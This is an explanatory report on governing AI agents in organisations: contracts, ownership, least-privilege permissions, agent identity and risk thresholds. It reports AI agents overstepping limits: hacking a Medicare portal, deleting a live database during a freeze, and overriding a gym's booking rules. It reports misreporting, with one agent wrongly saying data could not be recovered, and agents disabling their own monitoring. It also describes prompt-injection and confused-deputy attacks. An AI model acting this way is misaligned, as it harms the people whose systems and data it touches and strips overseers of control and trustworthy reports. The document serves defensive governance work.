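Several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent. The supply chain IMDA describes includes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. The system provider is normally the vendor that sells the finished product. Each company controls different parts of the system, so their contracts should set different obligations. The table below draws on advice from IMDA and CISA.

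| Party | What it controls | What the deployer should secure by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its built-in safeguards and its updates | Notice of changes and known weaknesses, often passed on by the vendor |
| Platform provider | Hosting, accounts and logs | Security duties, access to logs, help during incidents |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions, tools and default settings | Details of the AI features, a list of software components, warning of improper advice or actions, a way to switch AI features off |
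| Deployer | The purpose, permissions, staff and working procedures | Terms that match its own risk tolerance |

A deployer often has no direct contract with the model developer, or can only accept its standard terms. Its contract with the vendor should therefore require the vendor to pass on warnings from companies further up the supply chain. CISA and its co-authors also advise operators to control how vendors use operational data, and to ask whether a product can run without a constant internet connection. If a vendor refuses an important term, IMDA advises reconsidering whether the deployment fits the organisation's risk tolerance. That could mean choosing another product or keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

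A deployer and a vendor can agree by contract who pays for a failure, but the contract doesn't change who answers to the public for it. IMDA says that deployers and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Even if a vendor agrees to compensate the utility for a wrong pump setting, a regulator will ask the utility why it relied on the agent. The utility also can't leave the vendor to decide whether to use the agent, whether to accept the remaining risk or who should oversee the agent, because the vendor doesn't know local facts such as which district contains the hospital.

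*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia, involved much simpler technology. The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. A small-claims ruling binds almost no one beyond the parties, but higher courts are unlikely to be more receptive to the argument.

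### Senior review in advance: autonomous weapons

The civilian frameworks call for leaders to be involved but rarely specify which leaders must sign, or when. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, specifies both. It covers the department's own weapons and does not bind utilities, but it is a well-developed example of approval before use. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

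The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a system generally needs senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the system can work within limits of time and area and that its testing was realistic.

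The directive exempts some systems from the review, including certain supervised defences that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a human in the loop. The US government has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it manually. For instance, a commander might approve a defensive system for one ship and one night, and the system could then fire without further approval. Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System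 Directive* that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must still act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The department itself decides what "appropriate" means, which gives it latitude. The directive is much more specific about who must review a weapon than about how much judgment is enough. Its two reviews are still worth copying. A civilian organisation could require one signature before it pays for an agent and another before the agent gets access to real systems, with at least one signatory from outside the team that wants the agent.

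A new version of the directive is overdue. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no reliable public report of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the one to use.

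### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner can also go wrong if it only settles in advance whom to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

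One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had to take over in confusing conditions, and automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the system around them made those mistakes more likely.

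Article 26's requirements for competence and authority address part of this problem. An operator who understands the agent and can reject its proposals has more control than one who merely clicks "approve". The Act also requires the deployer to provide the competence, authority and support, so if a night operator receives no training, the utility has broken the law rather than the operator.

But a person can have both on paper and still lack control in practice. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat management director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues that a reviewer becomes a rubber stamp when an agent processes thousands of data points a second. He doubts that anyone will catch a deviation of 0.05 mm in a 10,000-line log. He would rather have people check the agent's rules and reasoning limits than its individual transactions. He gives no measurements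 to support this opinion, and it applies to some jobs more than others. The utility's operators see 50 pump proposals a day, which would take just over four hours to review at an illustrative five minutes each. That is feasible if the utility plans for the time, but an operator who has to fit all 50 into a spare half-hour has formal authority without real control.

Training can even make the crumple zone worse, because after an accident a signed training record is good evidence that the operator should have known better. None of the frameworks guarantees fair treatment for an overseer who had too little time or saw misleading information, so the organisation has to provide it. It should record who chose the agent, who set its limits and who decided how many proposals each operator would review. An investigation should begin with those people's decisions as well as the operator's last click.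 The organisation should also promise not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith that later proves unnecessary. The demands for competence and authority are a reasonable answer to Elish if organisations make these additions, but otherwise they mainly produce records that can be used to blame operators unfairly.

### Why reporting needs an owner

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health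 statistics agency, then hacked the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public and arrived at 2.42 am. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

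The first 54 days or so were mainly a failure of detection, which a reporting owner could not have fixed alone. The next 29 are harder to excuse because people at OpenAI knew by then. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company should have alerted the government sooner. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* lists immediate incident reporting among the changes he outlined.

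The Australian side lost time as well. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers both the reporting obligations of AI companies and escalation within government. An organisation therefore needs an owner for incoming warnings as well as outgoing reports. The owner of outgoing reports needs a deadline, a list of tested contacts and permission to call them before every fact is certain. If nobody acknowledges the report within a few hours, that person should phone someone else. The owner of incoming warnings needs to make sure someone reads the inbox at weekends.

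### Who owns what at the water utility

The hypothetical utility needs different people to own different parts of its agent's work. It ties the agent's login to a named manager so that everyone knows whose agent it is. The control-room operator approves pump settings but does not set the limits or accept the remaining risk, so the operator is not blamed for a bad design. The roles below are illustrative, and a small utility might combine several of them.

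| Decision | Owner | Stand-in or adviser | Authority the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | Chief operating officer | Heads of customer service, IT and engineering advise | Refuse or cancel the project |
| Set limits on ticket and office work | Head of IT | Security manager advises | Remove tools and permissions |
| Set limits on pump proposals | Chief engineer | Control-room supervisors advise | Fix the range of settings the agent may propose |
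| Accept the remaining risk | Chief executive | Board reviews the decision each year | Pay for more controls or narrow the use |
| Approve changes to office computers, where required | IT duty manager | Deputy on the same shift | Reject any change |
| Approve pump settings | Control-room operator on shift | Shift supervisor | Reject any proposal without a manager's permission |
| Stop the agent | Shift supervisor | IT duty manager stands in; any operator may stop it in an emergency | Stop first and explain afterwards |
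| Report incidents | Security manager | Company lawyer stands in | Contact regulators, customers and the vendor at any hour |
| Receive outside warnings | Security duty officer | IT duty manager stands in | Wake the owner of the affected system |

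## Defining what the system may do

The people who set an agent's limits have to write them down precisely enough for software to enforce them. The instruction "Handle IT tickets" does not specify whether the agent may delete a ticket or read one about the chief executive. The limits need to be a list of permitted actions that an engineer can turn into settings and an auditor can test.

### From a task to a list of permissions

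ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend many of the same measures as IMDA. An organisation could carry them out in six steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, including other agents and any features the vendor switched on by default.
2. Split each tool into read actions and write actions. Writing covers anything with an effect, such as sending, paying, installing or deleting.
3. Start from no access, and allow only the actions and data the task needs.
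4. Forbid by name the actions the agent must never take.
5. Give every permission an expiry time.
6. Log every change of permission, including who asked for it, who approved it and when it ends.

The third step probably causes the most argument, because extra access is convenient and its risks are hard to see until something goes wrong. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the latest software documentation. Read access needs the same scrutiny as write access, since an agent that can read all customer records and send email could leak those records. The joint guidance describes a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

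The third step produces an allow list, which blocks everything not on it, and the fourth produces a deny list, which blocks only what is on it. The allow list should be the main control, because nobody can foresee every harmful action and agents sometimes combine harmless tools in harmful ways. The deny list is useful for blocking specific uses of an allowed tool, and as a backstop if someone later widens the allow list by mistake.

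A ban on an action is much stronger than a filter that looks for suspicious phrases. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete a file, the agent can't delete it, however the request is worded. The ban should cover deleting the file by any means, not just one delete command, because a command line usually offers several other ways to delete the same file.

Browsers cause a similar problem, since one tool can reach millions of sites. When Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer directly, an agent sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites as one remedy.

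Allow lists also go out of date. If a vendor's update adds a delete function to a tool, the agent can do more even though nobody changed its permissions. The joint guidance therefore recommends approving specific versions of tools, and IMDA says a change to a tool or model may trigger a new review. Approving the exact source matters too, because attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

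The invented water utility runs its agent as three components with separate identities, so that text in a customer's ticket can't directly reach the pump tools. A single agent with one login would need every permission on the list. The limits below are illustrative.

| Component | May read | May change | Must never | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | The open ticket and that customer's record | Reply to the ticket and close it | Export records in bulk | When the ticket closes |
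| Office computers | List of computers and approved updates | Install approved updates, reset ordinary staff accounts | Change administrator accounts, logs or its own permissions | When the job finishes, or after an hour |
| Pumps | A copy of sensor readings | Add a proposal to the operator's queue | Send a command to the control system | At the end of the shift |

The queue for pump proposals accepts only a pump number and a speed within the range set by the chief engineer, say 40% to 80% of maximum. If the model proposes 95%, the queue rejects the proposal before an operator sees it.

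### A separate identity for each agent

An agent without its own identity usually runs under a person's. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) examines an open-source agent platform that by default inherits the privileges of the user who installs it. The agent can open any file that user can, including stored passwords and keys, unless the user turns on isolation. The log may also not show whether the user or the agent opened a file.

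ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. In a typical design, the agent's software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and a central registry holds the matching public key. The check works as follows:

1. The agent's software asks to connect to a service, such as the ticket system.
2. The service sends back a fresh random value.
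3. The agent's software signs that value with its private key.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key in the registry, and refuses the connection if the signature is wrong or the agent is not listed.

The private key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature because the random value changes each time. The agencies recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both sides prove their identity, so that the agent doesn't connect to an impostor either. They also tell organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running. This should reveal unregistered agents and old entries that should be deleted.

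IMDA adds that an agent's identity should belong to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. If the supervisor is another agent, the organisation should be able to trace the chain to a person.

A cryptographic identity proves which agent made a request, but not that the request is a good idea. An agent that obeys a prompt injection still has a genuine key. The agencies also recommend attestation, which proves that an agent is running the expected code. This has the same weakness, because a prompt injection changes the text the model reads, not the code.

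Technical standards for this are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper released in February, sets out NIST's plans. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a summary of the responses, but its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. A buyer can ask a vendor how its product identifies agents, but can't yet ask for conformity with a NIST standard for agent identity, because none is finished.

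### Credentials that expire

A credential is a secret that gives access to a system, such as a password or an access token. A thief can use a permanent credential until someone notices and cancels it. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them. If the utility's office component must install an update on 20 computers, it could receive a token that works only for that update on those computers and expires when the job ends.

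Keeping the real credential away from the agent is safer still. IMDA describes an arrangement in which the agent sends its request with a placeholder. An intermediary checks the request, fetches the real credential from a secure vault, inserts it and passes the request on. A prompt injection then can't make the agent reveal the credential, but it could still make the agent send a harmful request through the intermediary.

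Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a similar idea to its own payroll. According to IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues a new credential before each monthly run, setting out which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside it. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, so its account is partly an advertisement, but the design is sound. If the agent miscalculates the payroll, the maximum transfer limits the loss.

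Token expiry times do little to prevent fast mistakes. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a token that lasts 15 minutes would have given it enough time. Only a narrower permission would have prevented the deletion.

### Permission checks at every request

Some systems check an agent's permissions only at start-up and then reuse the result. ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the risk with an agent that sorts customer support tickets. An organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing it thoroughly and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on its earlier authorisation, the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds.

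The agencies' remedy is a central policy decision point, a service outside the agent that approves or refuses each request. For example, before the utility's ticket component opens a customer's record, the service could check which component sent the request, whose ticket it is handling, whether the record belongs to that customer and whether the permission is still valid. If an administrator withdraws the permission at 10.00, a request at 10.01 fails. The organisation must also decide what happens if the service fails. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when approval systems fail, and the same rule makes sense here.

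When an agent works for several people, IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, a junior employee could read confidential files by asking the agent to summarise them.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had its internal agent tested for this problem by the consultancy Knovel, which used seven user accounts across four areas of the business. The testers used accounts with restricted access to hold long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects. For instance, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel compared the answers with those that authorised users received, to detect leaks. Any organisation with several classes of user could copy this test.

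### Separation of duties and recorded delegation

Companies have long barred employees from approving payments they created themselves. The joint guidance applies the same principle to agents, with roles such as an "Orchestrator" that plans and assigns work, a "Reader" that gathers information, and an "Actuator" that makes changes. A prompt injection is most likely to enter through the reader, which handles outside material but has no write access. The actuator can do damage, so it should accept only a few well-defined requests.

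Separation works only if agents can't undo it, so the guidance says organisations should prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Without that ban, an agent could remove any limit that blocked it. An agent that can edit the registry, the policy service or another agent's permissions poses the same risk.

An agent can also widen its reach by passing work to a more powerful agent. The guidance prohibits unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of the whole chain of permission. Suppose a member of the utility's staff files a ticket asking for a password reset. The ticket component can't reset accounts, so it passes the job on as follows:

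1. It sends the office component a request containing only the type of action, the account number and the ticket number. IMDA prefers such fixed formats to free text, because they leave less room for a hidden instruction to travel between agents.
2. The policy service checks that the account belongs to the person who filed the ticket.
3. The office component receives permission to reset that one account within the next five minutes.
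4. The log records the employee, the ticket and both components.

If someone later questions the reset, an investigator can trace it from the office component back to the employee who asked for it.

### The confused deputy

These controls matter most against a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because developers can fix this weakness in an ordinary program but may never fully remove it from a model.

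The joint guidance gives the example of a procurement agent that an attacker misused through a minor tool. To save time, the organisation had given the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and had reviewed these permissions only once, at initial deployment. Other agents had also come to trust its output.

The agencies don't say which of their controls would have stopped this attack, but separation of duties seems the best candidate. If the agent that uses outside tools could draft payments but not approve them, the attacker could have produced only a draft. Read-only access to signed contracts would also have prevented the attacker from changing them. Cryptographic identity would not have helped, since the requests came from the genuine agent. A permission check at each request could have worked only if it considered where the request originated as well as the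 agent's own permissions.

The guidance describes a patching agent that deleted firewall logs at a malicious insider's request. The simplest remedy is to give the agent no write access to logs, which it never needed for installing patches. The agencies recommend this, and also want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Checking the insider's own rights would also have prevented the deletion, because the insider was outside the privileged IT group. But that check would not stop a dishonest administrator who had the right to delete logs, so blocking the agent's write access is the stronger control.

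David C passes on a rule from a discussion between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the utility's agent could do only what a customer could do directly while it reads that customer's ticket. Taken strictly, the rule would remove almost all of an agent's privileges when it reads a public web page. It is still a good starting point, and an organisation can record the exceptions it makes and who accepted them.

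### Why limits in the prompt are weaker

An organisation can tell an agent in its prompt never to delete customer records, or it can remove the agent's permission to delete them. The Singapore framework recommends removing the permission over relying on the prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. A model usually follows a written instruction, but everything else it reads also influences what it does. IMDA warns in its OpenClaw study that written limits "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". They also tend to vary between users, whereas an organisation can enforce a system setting for everyone.

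The same principle applies to procedures. If an agent must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, the software can keep the payment tool unavailable until the agent has done so. IMDA still accepts safeguards that use a model, for instance to detect harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules to cover. It advises adding more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

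In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, had been testing the agent during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still had access to the live database, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed its instructions. Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent's output had wrongly indicated that he could not.

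Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better recovery systems and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most important change because an agent in the development environment that has no credentials for the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores every instruction.

Instructions can also fail because an agent interprets them too broadly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI report from October about agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. IMDA advises organisations to keep logs, network limits and shutdown controls in a separate system that the agent cannot open or change.

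An organisation can set such limits only within its own systems, but its agent may also act on other organisations' systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The gym evidently did not enforce its booking limit well enough. For outside systems, IMDA recommends sending all the agent's outgoing requests through a checkpoint that controls which services it may contact and how often.

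Even system limits can fail if someone configures them badly. IMDA therefore recommends testing them by asking the agent to do things it should be unable to do. The utility could ask the ticket component to open another customer's record, and ask the pump component to propose a speed of 95%. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log. If either succeeds, the utility can fix the fault before an attacker finds it.

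### Tencent's permission scheme for CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose own engineers use it. It can plan, write, test and deploy code, so it needs a fairly wide action-space. IMDA's case study gives its default permissions:

| Action | Default rule | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and folder lists | No approval | Not applicable |
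| Edit files | Approval | One session |
| Run commands on the computer | Approval | Permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch material from the web | Approval | Not stated |
| Use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools | Allow, ask or deny, depending on the rules | Set by the rules, with an extra trust check for a new server |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. A prototype without access to live systems may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with passwords or customer data needs stricter ones. CodeBuddy also looks for suspicious commands and can ask for approval again even if the user has already approved a similar command. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy can require a new approval when a later version also writes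 an unexpected file.

The scheme follows most of the six steps. It separates reading from writing, is stricter about unfamiliar tools and makes approval for edits expire. Its weak point is that approval to run commands can last indefinitely, even though commands are the most powerful item in the table. A command can edit a file or fetch a web page, so a broad approval could bypass the rules for both. The check for suspicious commands is meant to catch this, but IMDA gives no figures on how often it succeeds. Letting the system read files without approval is also safe only if the project folder contains no passwords. An organisation that copies the scheme should probably make approval for commands expire too, at least on projects that can affect live systems.

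### Are narrow permissions too restrictive?

People may object that an agent with so few permissions is hardly worth having. Agents are useful because they can handle situations their designers didn't foresee, which a list of permitted actions doesn't cover. Constant refusals also annoy staff, who may respond by giving the agent an administrator's login. IMDA partly accepts this objection. Its OpenClaw study says that users face an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful. IMDA asks users to choose that access deliberately rather than accept the default.

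Narrow permissions need not be permanent. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving an agent more access in phases and taking it away after failures. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, phased in access to coding agents. From October 2025, it let only its own staff use two agents, on low-risk systems and without Model Context Protocol connections. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved connections, and tested both against simulated attacks. It has since begun a second phase, which will extend access to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. IMDA's account shows that phased access is workable. It doesn't show how much risk this approach removes, because it includes no measurements of productivity or incidents.

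Another reply is to let the agent act freely where it can do little harm, such as in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. GovTech found that sandboxes reduced the burden on staff, because agents could run some commands inside them without asking for approval each time. But IMDA warns that containers, a common way to isolate software, share parts of the underlying system, and that a program can sometimes escape from them. It recommends also limiting network access and using separate identities.

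The utility could use both methods. Its office component might work for a month on copies of 20 office computers, then install updates on 20 real ones before it gets access to the rest. The log of refused requests would show which permissions it lacked, and the head of IT could grant those the work required. These numbers are illustrative, and the right amount of access for each kind of action depends on its risk.

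Some tasks will still need broad access to sensitive systems, even with phases and sandboxes. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The joint guidance is stricter and limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many organisations will find that too cautious, but they should be able to explain why a particular task justifies the access it needs.

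## Setting risk thresholds for autonomy

To judge whether a task justifies the access it needs, an organisation has to estimate the task's risk and compare it with a limit, called a risk threshold. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with how much harm it would do. The threshold works best if managers set it before they see how convenient the agent is.

### What makes an action risky

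IMDA lists factors that affect impact and likelihood, with an example of lower and higher risk for each. The table leaves out reversibility, which IMDA counts under impact.

| | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error in the work | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions |
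| Impact | Access to external systems | Internal or isolated tools | Sending data to other companies' services |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reading a database with a few set tools | Changing the database, or using any program on a computer |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Listing the action points from a meeting | Applying a subtle data-sharing policy to outside requests |
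| Likelihood | Access to external systems | Reading documents that trusted staff maintain | Reading the open web |
| Likelihood | Outside provider | In-house agent with full visibility | Vendor's agent with little visibility |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand over work |

Access to external systems appears twice because an agent can leak data to those systems and attackers can send it instructions through them. Stability Solutions, a company that builds blockchain systems, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. It judged the risk to be higher for Howard, an agent it built to answer outsiders' questions, so it gave Howard a separate set of data and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent saw them. But the company's other agents choose Howard's data, so a mistake by one of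 them could still expose a secret.

IMDA also recommends threat modelling, or working out the specific steps an attacker might take. One method, taint tracing, follows untrusted material through the system. At the invented water utility, staff would trace the text of a customer's ticket to see whether any of it could reach the office component or the pump queue.

IMDA doesn't give the factors weights or scores. Many organisations add their own using a grid, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A trivial fault that happens daily then scores 5, the same as a very unlikely disaster. These risks need very different treatment, so a single score shouldn't determine how much autonomy an agent gets.

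### Why reversibility needs its own question

ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Separating reversibility from impact is useful because reversibility determines whether a later check can help. Someone can move a meeting that an agent booked for the wrong day, but a later audit can't undo the leak if the agent emails a confidential file to a customer. IMDA adds that an action becomes harder to reverse when it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

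An action can also be easier to reverse than its consequences. The utility can return a pump to its old speed in seconds, but that won't repair a burst main. Reversal may depend on something the agent can destroy, as PocketOS found when its coding agent deleted the backups along with the database. Before calling an action reversible, the organisation should establish how soon someone would notice a mistake, what they would need to undo it and whether they have practised doing so.

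### How Dayos divided its IT tickets

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, built an agent that receives all of its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, the agent replaced the company's old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before it went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

1. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
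2. Can anyone undo the action?
3. Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Risk | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
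| 3 | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts it until the ticket closes. The agent also records how it classified the request and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits a selection of these records biweekly. In Tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries connected systems, looks for the probable cause and writes a summary for the engineer. Dayos keeps the agent out of Tier 3, but will reconsider particular actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in real environments.

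The scheme concentrates engineers' time where mistakes would be serious, and it is simple enough for staff to remember. However, an organisation should fix its weaknesses before copying it. None of the three questions covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake, so a ticket type it handles badly could end up in Tier 1. Password resets are also less reversible than they look. If an impostor requests one, the attacker is the person who confirms the agent's proposal, and a later audit won't recover what was stolen. The line between an "access request" in Tier 1 and a "permission modification" in Tier 3 also needs an exact definition, because an agent could misclassify one as the other.

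IMDA reports the savings but no error rates or audit results, so the case doesn't show how much risk remains. The percentages are shares of Dayos's tickets, and another company's could divide differently.

### How MSD matches its reviews to the level of agency

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents for tasks such as preparing clinical trial protocols. Unlike Dayos, which sorts individual kinds of work, MSD sorts whole agents into five levels of agency. The levels are based on factors including an agent's permissions, the data it can use and how closely people oversee it.

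The level determines how much scrutiny an agent gets. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels need a review by the company's system architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels and is building software that enforces policy while the agent runs. It intends to have this in place before enabling those levels.

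MSD also restricts agents built into vendors' products to those products by default, because their behaviour across several platforms may be untested. An organisation could combine the two approaches, using levels like MSD's to decide who reviews a new agent and tiers like Dayos's to decide what the agent may do after review.

### Do the frameworks set actual thresholds?

None of the main frameworks gives a general figure for acceptable risk. IMDA says that some risk always remains after an organisation adds its controls, and leaves the organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

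NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance. In NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to include AI in their formal statements of risk appetite and risk tolerance. Appetite is the broad amount of risk an organisation will take to reach its goals, and tolerance sets narrower limits for a particular goal. They recommend reassessing tolerance for AI often because attacks and defences keep changing. The draft also gives security outcomes suggested priorities from 1 to 3, which an organisation can change to suit its own tolerance.

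This restraint is reasonable, since a hospital and a games studio shouldn't accept the same risks. But it also lets managers choose a tolerance to fit the agent they already want. An auditor can partly guard against this by checking whether managers signed the tolerance statement before they chose the product.

The EU AI Act comes closer to a legal threshold. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify that level, but Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A provider might specify that no more than 1 in 10,000 proposals may fall outside a pump's safe range, and would then have to show test results. An authority could challenge that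 figure as too lax, but the Act doesn't provide one to replace it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners set a qualitative limit by restricting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they don't define "low-risk". Their guidance also recommends that several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve a high-stakes action. It probably includes high-stakes actions, even though agents are limited to low-risk tasks, because a low-risk task can lead to a dangerous step. Elsewhere, the agencies ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own.

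The operational technology guidance has the most numbers, though they come from a fictional example. CISA and its co-authors imagine an organisation that is considering AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. The organisation sets these requirements:

- The system detects potential failures 30 days in advance.
- Data collection stays within 80% of network bandwidth.
- Downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.
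- Overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%.
- False alarms are "rare" and give operators enough context to act.

Most of these figures measure whether the system is worth buying. Only the bandwidth limit caps a possible harm, and the false-alarm requirement, which matters most to operators, has no number. The assessment names premature replacement of equipment as the risk but doesn't mention that the system might miss a real failure.

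False alarms can be "rare" as a share of all checks and still outnumber real alarms. The guidance elsewhere tells operators to understand how false alarms compare with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a system makes 1,000 checks a month, 10 of which precede a real failure. If it detects 9 of those 10 and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other checks, it will produce about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones, so operators who respond will find nothing wrong roughly five times out of six. A requirement that at least half of all alarms be real would be much easier to test than a requirement that false alarms be "rare".

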